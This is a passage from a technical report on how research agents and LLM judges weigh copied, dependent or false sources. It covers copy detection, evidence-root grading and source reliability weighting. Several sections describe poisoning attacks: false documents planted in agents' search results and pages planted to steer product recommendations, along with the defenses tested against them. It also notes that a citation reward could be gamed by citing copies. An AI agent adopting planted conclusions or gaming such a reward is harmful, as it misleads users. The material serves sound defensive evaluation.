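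This example assumes that the reader would have seen any report that gave a different number. A research agent that searches for "Norvik ferry 412,000 passengers" will mostly get pages containing that number, so their agreement is even weaker evidence that it is correct. A search for "Norvik ferry passengers 2024" is more likely to return a different count if one has been published.

### When sources are partly dependent

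Sources often share only some of their errors. Two newspapers may interview different passengers but take the annual total from the same press office. The formula that Kohli used for panels of model judges can also give the effective number of independent sources, $n_{\text{eff}} = n/[1 + (n-1)r]$, where $n$ is the number of sources and $r$ is the correlation between their errors.

The effective number of sources, $n_{\text{eff}}$, comes from averaging numerical estimates. If each estimate has error variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance is $\sigma^2[1+(n-1)r]/n$, the same as for $n_{\text{eff}} = n/[1+(n-1)r]$ independent estimates. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more such sources can never raise this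 above 1/0.5, or 2.

The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the exact value for sources that each issue three reports, each correct 65% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88. With a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

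Shao and colleagues also asked several models to estimate the probability that a claim was true from reports like these. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right weight to agreeing reports. Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted, giving three agreeing reports a weight of 2.64 when the correct weight was 1.70. GPT-6 Luna gave them only 0.67, so its estimate stayed too close to the starting probability. The two accurate models reasoned at low effort, while the other two didn't use extended reasoning, so this isn't purely a comparison of model size.

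The prompts included the exact correlation and labeled every report's source, so the results show that some current models can do the arithmetic. Before doing that arithmetic, a research agent must work out which sources copied others, which is harder.

A simple remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This is right for exact copies, but it discards evidence when reports from the same source contain separate information. When reports shared a source label but erred independently, the instruction moved the answers of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol about 21 percentage points (root mean square) from the correct probability. Haiku did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. A developer would need to know roughly how much copying to expect before adopting the rule.

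Political theorists have studied the same problem in voting. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are each right more than half the time and vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in 1992. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), strong positive correlation in that setting can keep the majority's accuracy from approaching certainty, however large the electorate. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that adding voters achieves little if they will vote the same way.

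The correlation between votes doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is right, as Kaniovski showed in 2010. For example, each voter in a very large electorate might be right 60% of the time. If on half of all questions everyone repeats one leader, and on the other half everyone decides independently, the correlation between any two votes is 0.5 and the majority is right about 80% of the time. If instead each voter has a 71% chance of repeating the leader on every question, the correlation is still 0.5, but the majority always follows the leader and is right only 60% of the time. In *Bridging Dependence* (2026), Karge translates opinion-leader models of this kind into standard correlation measures.

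In the second electorate, the majority would still be reliable if fewer than one voter in six copied the leader, because the independent voters would outvote those who copied even when the leader was wrong. Similarly, a few copies among many independent sources do little harm. But a research agent often has only three or four sources for a claim, and one press release can easily be the origin of most of them.

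The dependence can also arise inside the agent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or an upstream tool may provide much less information than their three messages suggest. If three subagents each report 412,000 passengers after reading the same page, an orchestrator that sees only their notes may mistake this for independent agreement.

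### Using shared mistakes to detect copying

Copied pages don't always credit their source. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed a way to detect copying from the content alone. The paper is part of truth discovery, the study of how to find the correct value when many databases or websites disagree.

The method relies on questions usually having one right answer and many wrong ones. Accurate sources will often agree without copying each other, but independent sources will rarely make the same mistake, so shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared facts.

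A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct value under the settings Dong and colleagues used in their main test. They assumed that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, that a copier copies 80% of its values, and that the initial odds of copying are 1 to 4. Each shared correct value then multiplies the odds by 1.2, each shared error by 400, and each disagreement by 0.2. Ten shared correct values would raise the odds to only about 1.5 to 1, while a single shared error would raise them to 100 to 1.

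Detecting shared errors depends on knowing which values are wrong, which in turn depends on knowing which sources copied. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating which sources copied and recounting the votes with less weight for copiers, using the answers from each recount to estimate the copying again. A source that certainly copied from one other source still counts for 0.2 of a vote, because it may have supplied any given value independently.

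In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The third source makes three mistakes, and the fourth and fifth copy it. A simple vote picks the wrong employer for three researchers because each copied error gets three votes, while the correct answer gets at most two. If the copying is known, those three votes count as only 1.4, and the correct answer wins for two of the three researchers. The first two sources disagree about the remaining researcher, so the algorithm also has to give more weight to the source that was right about the others.

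Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores. They checked 100 books against the covers:

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Vote weighted by each store's estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Vote with copy detection | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, also allowing for similar spellings | 89% |

In a larger comparison, the simple vote and the method with both improvements disagreed on 143 books. The improved method was right on 119 of them and the simple vote on 15. Being copied often also did not indicate quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores was right 58% of the time.

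*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared errors is a much weaker way to detect copying when the copied source is accurate, because there are few errors to find. In one simulation by Dong and colleagues, 1,000 sources that simply copied a false value could not get it accepted over the true one. But four copiers were enough when the original source was right about everything else and the copiers altered a fifth of what they copied.

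Research agents also have fewer facts to compare. The bookstore analysis compared pairs of stores that listed at least ten of the same books, whereas four web pages about a ferry may share only a few facts. Even so, if all four pages give the same wrong launch year for the ferry, they probably have a common origin, and their agreement on 412,000 passengers should count for little.

### Do models count copies as confirmation?

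Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models preferred some types of source over others, but that repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Their remedy reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for nearly identical text published by different outlets. Their software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy.

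The true share is probably higher. The sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so it lacked many articles' copies. The software also looked only for similar wording, so it would miss two journalists who each rewrote the same press release. When the researchers labeled 150 of the linked pairs, they found 27 false matches caused by shared text such as login notices. Removing such text eliminated most of the false matches but left the total at 18.9%.

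Of the 123 pairs that were genuine copies, 52 were stories from a news agency, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated content, 8 reproduced a press release, and 1 came from an aggregator.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether model judges treat copies as extra evidence. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", so the models couldn't rely on memory. Each judge saw one or more reports of a claim from invented news outlets and had to answer true or false. The table shows how often each judge accepted the false claims.

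| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies from one outlet | Three copies with a note that they share a source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 0% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 62% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 61% | 0% | 100% |

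The mistake here is to give three identical reports much more weight than one. Accepting a claim isn't necessarily a mistake, since the judges had no way to tell the false claims from true ones about invented people and accepted both at similar rates. Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly gave the repeated reports too much weight, and the note that they were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% could be chance.

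Llama 3.2 seems to have responded mainly to the number of outlets, since it rejected every claim when all three copies came from the same outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to wording and accepted every claim that appeared in three different phrasings, although rewording a story doesn't require any new reporting.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did react to the note, but too strongly. If it had treated the three copies as one source, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with one report. Instead it accepted none, not even the true ones. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, it chose that every time it saw the note, which is more reasonable. A false note saying that the copies were independent had no significant effect on any judge.

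Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted a claim less often when they saw ten copies of it than when they saw three. This resembles the Bayes example, where unanimous agreement eventually becomes suspicious, but the models probably didn't reason this way. Llama 3.2 also accepted the claim less often when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, so prompt length may explain its result. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts exceeded the length limit and counted as rejections, but even without them its acceptance rate was only 61%.

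These judges are small or old by current standards, and they read single sentences about fictional people instead of full articles. The frontier models that Shao and colleagues tested handled dependence far better when the prompt described it. No comparable test shows how well current models notice copying that nobody has pointed out.

### Removing copies before judging

If a judge ignores warnings about copies, software can remove the copies before the judge sees them. Metales and colleagues grouped linked articles into chains and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain. They first tested this in a simulation of a model that learns from a stream of news, where each copied lie appeared as one original and ten copies. The share of copied lies the judges accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

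The gain was limited because one missed copy makes a single source look like two. The software caught 92% of lightly edited copies, but the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or 57%. Someone spreading a lie can therefore make it more likely to appear independently supported by publishing more copies.

Rewording defeated the software completely. It linked none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which ignores wording and looks for new details. It extracts names, numbers, dates and quotations from both reports and calculates

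$$\text{novelty} = \frac{\text{details in the later report that the earlier one lacks}}{\text{all details in the later report}}.$$

The test treats the later report as a copy if the novelty is below 40%. It caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had rewritten, and 74% when phi4 had been told to add invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

The researchers then inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both tests on them. The table shows the share of claims the judge accepted, first when it saw every report and then when it saw one report per chain.

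| Claims | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False, spread by direct copies | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| False, spread by reworded copies | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| False, from two colluding outlets | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |
| True | 51% → 49% | 34% → 24% |

The results for direct copies are too favorable because the researchers chose those articles from chains that the same software had found. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem, but they come from only 20 sets of rewrites by one model. Llama 3.2 also stopped accepting nearly a third of the true claims it had previously accepted, because repetition had led it to accept those too.

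Removing copies didn't help against colluding outlets, which agree on a lie but write separate stories, leaving no copies to remove. A rule that skipped the judge and accepted any claim with two separate chains did even worse. It accepted 99% of these lies and rejected half of the true claims.

For research agents, ordinary journalism is probably the more common problem. The novelty test detected only 11 of 63 real pairs of articles that shared a source. A journalist who rewrites the ferry operator's press release may add the mayor's name, last year's figures and a quotation from a passenger, but this year's passenger count still comes from the operator. An agent would have to trace that number specifically, because new details elsewhere in the article add no evidence for it.

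### Correct answers with a single evidence root

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to trace claims this way in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that an automatic grader had already marked correct.

Their test has six layers. A model judge receives the question, the retrieved pages and the answer with its citations, and works through the layers until the answer fails one. The grade is the number of that layer, or 7 if the answer passes all six.

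| Layer | What the answer must do | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing, relevant page for its main claim | 23 (9.0%) |
| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim | 4 (1.6%) |
| 3 | Cite sources with at least two separate evidence roots | 85 (33.2%) |
| 4 | Notice any substantial conflict among the sources | 32 (12.5%) |
| 5 | Summarize agreement without distorting it, or say which source takes which side of a conflict | 25 (9.8%) |
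| 6 | Weigh conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency | 2 (0.8%) |
| None | | 85 (33.2%) |

The most common failure was false corroboration, in which an answer's supporting sources all traced back to one origin. It occurred in 85 answers, or 37% of the 229 that cited at least two supporting sources. Checking only whether each page supported the claim would not have caught this. A different 85 answers passed every layer.

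At the third layer, the judge traces each source's support to its origin, or root. Reposts, paraphrases, articles based on the same press release and separate queries of the same dataset share a root. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to the same event have different roots. A page that cites "several outlets" has no root of its own, so the judge counts it with the reports it summarizes.

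For the Norvik ferry, the operator's press release and the newspapers that repeated it would count as one root. A port authority's own count of people boarding would be a second root. If the port authority had just republished the operator's figures, there would still be only one root.

The judge has to infer all this from the text, and some of its clues are ambiguous. Its instructions list identical numbers as one sign of a shared root, but independent sources that are correct will also give identical numbers, which is why Dong and colleagues put little weight on shared correct values. All 256 answers were correct, so the judge may have merged some independent sources. It likely also counted some sources with a shared root as independent, since many articles don't say where a number came from.

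Zhao and colleagues caution against generalizing from the audit. The data come from one service and are mainly in Chinese. The test also covers one main claim in a fairly short answer, whereas a research report may contain hundreds of claims, many with only one citation.

### Training a model on evidence roots

Zhao and colleagues next trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to apply the test. Real answers rarely reach the later layers, so the team constructed 4,607 training examples by rewriting answers and sometimes adding invented pages to the search results. After training, the model correctly graded 83.9% of the answers in a separate benchmark, up from 38.3%. The best larger model they tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 86.6%.

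The trained judge then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed sets of retrieved pages. A different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions, and the average grade rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 after 200 steps.

| Grade | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no valid citation) | 186 | 20 |
| 2 (one supporting source) | 42 | 4 |
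| 3 (one evidence root) | 123 | 172 |
| 4 (missed a conflict) | 63 | 110 |
| 5 (poor summary or attribution) | 53 | 123 |
| 6 (poor weighing of a conflict) | 20 | 33 |
| 7 (passed every layer) | 25 | 50 |

Most of the improvement came from the first two layers. Answers without at least two supporting citations fell from 228 to 24, while the average grade of the other answers rose only from 4.16 to 4.34. If that average had stayed at 4.16, the overall grade would still have reached about 4.02, so roughly 87% of the gain came from citing at least two relevant sources.

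The model got somewhat better at avoiding false corroboration. Of the answers with at least two supporting sources, the share that relied on one root fell from 43% to 35%. But the number of such answers rose from 123 to 172, because many more answers now cited several sources. The model couldn't run new searches, so it couldn't find a second root when the retrieved pages contained only one. An agent that could search again might improve more, but the researchers didn't test this. The reward didn't depend on whether the answers were correct, and the researchers don't claim that accuracy improved.

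The reward scale could encourage models to cite several copies of one source, which is the problem the test is meant to detect. It converts the grade into a score of (grade − 1)/6, so an answer that cites one source for its main claim gets 0.17, while one that cites three copies of that source gets 0.33. Giving both answers the same score would remove that incentive.

Some claims have only one possible origin. If the ferry operator is the only organization that counts passengers, no independent count exists. A careful answer would attribute the number to the operator and cite its page once, and it would score a 2 on this test.

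## When the sources themselves are wrong

An agent that reports its sources perfectly will also repeat their mistakes. Suppose 5% of the statements an agent takes from web pages are false, and it copies every statement accurately and links to the right page. Its report will have perfect citation recall and precision, but 5% of its claims will be false.

The citation can also make a false claim look as if someone has checked it. A person who finds the Norvik ferry's passenger count in an anonymous forum post can see where it came from. In a research report, the same number appears as fact, with a link that looks just like a link to official statistics. Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, makes a similar complaint about news. He says in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)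 that AI companies hide bylines and editorial principles from audiences.

### One convincing false document

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues tested whether research agents would accept false information that looked credible. They took the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench and had a language model invent a false conclusion for each. For a task on how to simulate a catalyst in an electric field, the false conclusion was that a chemistry program had a new setting that solved the problem, that a review in *Nature Catalysis* had called it the most reliable method, and that 92% of research groups had adopted it. The model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 100 conclusions were false.

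They added these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without putting anything on the real web. Each agent ran on three models, which gave six configurations. They also tested Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it only mentioned or refuted it. The model judge agreed with human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports.

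Except where the table says otherwise, the agents could find up to three documents, written like scientific papers and attributed to prestigious institutions.

| What varied | Condition | Six open configurations, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false documents | None | 0% | Not given |
| | One | 54.7% | 27% |
| | Three | 61.0% | 54% |
| Apparent authority | High | 61.0% | 54% |
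| | Medium | 57.7% | 46% |
| | Low | 46.2% | 8% |
| Style | Paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| | News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| | Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| When the agent first met them | First search | 40.5% | Not tested |
| | Later searches | 44.2% | Not tested |
| | Just before writing | 85.5% | Not tested |
| Place in the search results | Front | 66.2% | Not tested |
| | Back | 64.5% | Not tested |

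The 0% is unsurprising, because an agent was unlikely to invent the same false conclusion by itself. A single document raised the average to 54.7%. Adding more made little difference to the open-source agents, and the rate with five documents was 58.3%.

Timing had the largest effect. WebThinker adopted 27.7% of the false conclusions when the documents appeared in its first search, but 87.7% when they appeared just before writing. The lower early rate probably came from later searches displacing the false material, since WebThinker rarely rejected the same kind of material at the end. This is another reason not to rely only on early checks.

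The authority test changed only details of the apparent publisher, such as its name and web address, and kept the writing quality the same. Style had a larger effect on the open-source agents, but it also changed how much detail a document contained. A paper had room for methods and benchmark results, while a post compressed the same claims into a few lines. The agents may have responded to the detail rather than the academic format.

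Search rank may have had little effect because each search returned ten results, and their order matters little if the agent reads all ten. The experiment doesn't show that a page ranked fiftieth would be equally dangerous, because the agent would probably never see it.

Gemini's results are harder to compare with the others. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for a user's own files and left its web search on. Gemini may have treated the documents as material the user wanted it to use. But it evidently doesn't accept everything it receives, because it adopted the false conclusion in only 8% of cases when the publisher looked unimpressive.

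More capable models weren't reliably safer. Qwen3.5-397B, which ranked between the other two models on a general capability index, had the lowest adoption rate in both open-source agents. When an agent retrieved at least one false document, it adopted the false conclusion in 51% to 81% of runs, depending on the configuration.

The 54.7% is the risk when the agent's search has access to a false document tailored to the question and full of supporting detail. Most wrong pages on the web are less convincing, so these figures don't estimate how many ordinary reports reach false conclusions.

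### Why the models didn't catch them

Five models with web search had classified all 5,933 documents as misleading when asked directly. Three of the five were the same models that ran the open-source agents. This does not necessarily mean that the models can detect false documents perfectly but fail to do so during research.

However, the researchers kept a document only if none of the five models judged it to be real. Otherwise, they had it rewritten and tested it again. The perfect score therefore doesn't measure how often models detect false pages, and a model might do much worse on pages that hadn't been filtered this way.

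The same model could reject a document when asked to judge it alone, yet repeat that document's conclusion when writing a report. When judging a single document, the model searched for evidence about its central claim, but for a report it had to combine many documents and had no explicit instruction to check whether each was true.

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways to close this gap in DeerFlow. First, they prompted the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified. Any claim that mattered to the conclusion needed either a primary source or independent reliable sources that didn't appear to repeat one another. If the evidence was weak, outdated or conflicting, the agent had to qualify the claim or leave it out.

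The second defense was a separate agent that revised the finished report. It searched for evidence on each important claim, then kept, corrected, qualified or removed the claim.

| Defense | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Verification prompt | 37% to 57% |
| Claim-by-claim revision | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Both defenses helped every model, but unevenly. Using them together worked best for two of the three models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 57% with the prompt, 58% with revision and 62% with both. The difference of a few points could be chance, but combining the defenses clearly didn't help that model further.

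The reviser used the same model and search environment as the writer, and the environment still contained the false documents. The reviser could therefore find the document that had misled the writer and treat it as confirmation. The researchers measured only false conclusions, so the results don't show how many true claims the defenses removed.

### When a page contradicts what the model knows

Sometimes a model that can answer a question correctly on its own gives a wrong answer after reading a page that contains an error. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 15 systems. They first found questions that each system answered correctly without any documents, then gave it a passage in which they had changed one statement to support a specific wrong answer.

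The systems received one of two instructions. The strict version told them to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if a document seemed mistaken. The soft version let them rely on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the documents. These are the average rates at which the systems switched to the wrong answer on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
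|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents that reinforcement learning had trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

On unaltered passages, average accuracies under the two instructions were within half a point of each other in every group. In this test, the strict instruction therefore had a clear drawback and no visible benefit. In a separate check of two small models on 500 questions, the strict instruction made the models abandon more right answers and did not clearly help them correct wrong ones.

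Telling an agent to use only what its sources contain is an obvious way to discourage fabrication, but it also makes the agent more likely to repeat a source's mistake. One compromise would be to have the agent search again when a page contradicts something the model is confident about, before using either version. The model's own knowledge could then prompt a search, but the agent could not use it as an uncited replacement for the page's claim.

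The search-trained agents switched most often, but the cause isn't clear. Zhou and colleagues scored each system only on questions whose answers it already knew, so the question sets differed, and they didn't compare the agents with versions that had no search training. The test also covers only facts that models remember. A model usually has no memory of something like a small ferry's passenger count to compare with the page.

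Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to name the code assigned to an item, or abstain. The model had no prior knowledge of the codes. When a tool returned a record with the wrong code, the model repeated it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder reran the test four days later. In a third study, where the model was told in advance to inspect the records, it repeated a wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when a tool supplied it and in all 60 when it appeared as ordinary text. So a claim didn't have to come from a tool for the model to accept it.

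Marking the record "unchecked" didn't help either. The model still repeated the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and it became less likely to use correct records, giving the right code in 3 of 12 trials instead of 11 of 12. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code. It used the tool every time and never repeated a wrong code in 96 trials. This was one artificial task, and there is some reason to accept a record when it's the only one available. Still, the reliable tool seems to have helped far more than the warning label.

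### Which sites AI tools cite

How much this matters depends on how often agents encounter bad pages. The 2026 audits mostly cover chatbots and search tools, which answer faster and read less than research agents.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four tools cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified 16% of those as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

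The 16% figure is probably too low. When the researchers tried Pangram on 105 articles from sites known for publishing AI text, it missed 31%. If it misses the same share of AI-written pages among those cited, and almost never flags human writing, the true figure is about 23%. ChatGPT's rate also seems to be calculated from all the pages it cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. If they could read an average share of its pages, its rate would be about 10%, still far below Copilot's.

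AI-written pages can be accurate, and the audit didn't check whether these were. But an agent may cite text that another model wrote from memory, so a hallucination could end up with a real URL and a citation. A list of trusted major sites would catch few of these pages, because 97% of them came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. The tools cited 59% of all the sites only once.

Some sources are state propaganda. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, found that chatbots serve content from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). Two months earlier, Euronews had reported that chatbots were citing propaganda from an EU-sanctioned Russian outlet (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026).

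Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, did better on source quality in the largest of these audits. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. The sites the summaries cited were more credible on average than those on the first page of results, but the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims in the summaries. Around 4% of the claims conflicted with the cited page, and for the other 7% the researchers found nothing relevant in the text they could retrieve.

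Source quality and support for claims turned out to be largely independent, so a developer has to work on both.

An earlier study, *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), found the opposite, that AI Overviews cited less credible sites than ordinary search. It used a fixed set of questions, sorted sites into broad categories, and had ratings for only about a fifth of the sites. Xu and colleagues used a continuous scale and newer, more varied searches. Google may also have changed its system between the two studies, so both results could have been right when the researchers collected their data.

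### Audits of news answers

The latest large audit by broadcasters seems to be the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers, sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. The EBU was still quoting the first two figures in July 2026, as Advanced Television reported. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

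These results are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models. The results also combine several kinds of failure that need different remedies, such as misquoting a good article and accurately repeating a bad one.

More recent tests by British fact-checkers had mixed results. In August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published corrections. A published correction therefore helps only if the model finds it and gives it more weight than the pages repeating the original claim.

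For a separate benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

Mistakes like these can arise even when every page the tool read was correct. A page about a benefit payment may have been accurate in 2024, or may still be accurate for Scotland, but an answer based on it can be wrong if it omits the date or place. For claims that change over time, a checker should confirm both the source's content and when it was last updated. A retracted scientific paper poses a similar problem because its text can remain online and fully support a claim.

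### Giving better sources more weight

To favor reliable sources, a system needs a way to rate them. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating research agents, has a model rate each cited site's reputation, separately from whether the citation supports the claim. Government agencies and leading universities score 9 or 10, while social media and unverified blogs score 1 to 3. Each site counts once per report, however often the report cites it, so an agent that takes its main conclusion from one bad blog could score well by citing nine respectable sites for minor details.

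*SourceBench* (2026) evaluates the page in more detail, including whether a named author has verifiable credentials and whether the site discloses its owners and funding. These criteria are useful, but they reward the appearance of accountability. A dishonest site that supplies plenty of ownership details could score higher on disclosure than a respected scientist's personal page that lacks them.

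Ratings can also change which pages an agent reads. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \text{reliability weight}.$$

Peer-reviewed papers had a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. A blog with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.40 and rank below a government page with a similarity of 0.6, which would score 0.54.

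The test used 120 health documents, 10 of them deliberately misleading, and 10 questions with five results each. Weighting raised the number of relevant results from 24 to 36 out of 50, but reduced the number of misleading results only from 16 to 14. That number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

That reduction is disappointing, since every misleading document had one of the low-weight labels. It was likely small because the system reordered only the 15 documents most similar to each question, which may not have included enough good documents to replace the misleading ones. The researchers also set the weights by hand and gave the system each document's true type. On the open web, it would have to infer the type, and Zhu and colleagues found that false documents were most persuasive when they looked like papers.

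An accurate source can also mislead a reader who doesn't know who paid for it. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a review by a paid affiliate. The review supports the recommendation, so the citation passes, but the reader may mistake the review for an independent opinion.

Their audit checks whether the source has a relevant relationship with the subject, whether the answer adopts the source's claim, whether the relationship matters for that claim, and whether the answer discloses the relationship. A case counts as an omission only if the first three are true and the last is false. If any of the four is unknown, the case stays unresolved, so failing to find a commercial tie is never treated as proof of independence. The researchers tested this logic only on artificial records and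 do not estimate how often real answers omit such ties.

A report can fairly cite the Norvik ferry's operator for the timetable or the size of its ships. If it cites the operator for the claim that the Norvik is the most comfortable ferry on the coast, it should present that as the operator's opinion.

### Deliberate manipulation

Some people publish misleading pages to influence what AI tools recommend. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of such threats to search and research tools. None of the studies tested planted web pages on a commercial research agent from start to finish, so nobody has published a realistic success rate.

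The same paper tested several defenses in a small simulated web, with 20 categories of invented products and one clearly best product in each. Two of the defenses concern how an agent weighs evidence. One, a cross-checking prompt, instructed the agent to draw conclusions only from claims that several independent sources supported.

The other defense added single-source labels. When an agent reads about an unfamiliar term on one site and then searches for it, every page it finds will mention the term, so those pages aren't independent evidence that the term matters. The system therefore labeled them as following from a single source and told the agent not to treat them as decisive.

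| Defense | Recommended the manipulator's product | Recommended the best product despite manipulation | Recommended the best product without manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Cross-checking prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Single-source labels | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

The prompt cut the manipulator's success by more than half, but mostly by making the agent more reluctant to answer. Under manipulation, the agent recommended nothing in 22.5% of runs, and it was right less often than with no defense. Even without manipulation, it recommended nothing in 12.5% of runs. That might be a good trade for a decision about medical treatment, but someone choosing a vacuum cleaner may prefer an agent that makes a recommendation.

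The labels were less effective against manipulation but didn't reduce correct answers. They made no significant difference when more than one site appeared to support the planted material (18.8% without labels, 17.5% with them). As with copied sources, the number of sites doesn't show whether they are independent.

The agent in this experiment ran only three rounds of searching, and most of the results come from two lightweight models. These effects could be much larger or smaller in a commercial product.

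### Primary sources and weak sources

The verification prompt that Zhu and colleagues tested accepts either a primary source or several independent sources. A primary source is the original record, such as the text of a law, a company's accounts or the paper that reports an experiment. It is more reliable than any number of secondary sources that repeat it, because they can introduce new mistakes but can't correct the ones already in the original.

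Suppose a ferry operator's ticket records are right 95% of the time, and a newspaper copies them correctly 95% of the time. A figure from one newspaper is right about 90% of the time. If three newspapers agree, a copying mistake becomes unlikely, but the figure can't be more reliable than the records. An agent that can open the records gains nothing from citing the newspapers as well.

Secondary sources can together be better evidence than a primary source if each gathered its own data. For example, a port authority and a research institute that each counted passengers could be more reliable together than the operator's own records. Suppose a claim starts at even odds. A primary source that supports true claims 95% of the time and false ones 5% of the time raises the claim's probability to 95%. Two independent sources with rates of 90% and 10% raise it to 81/82, or about 99%.

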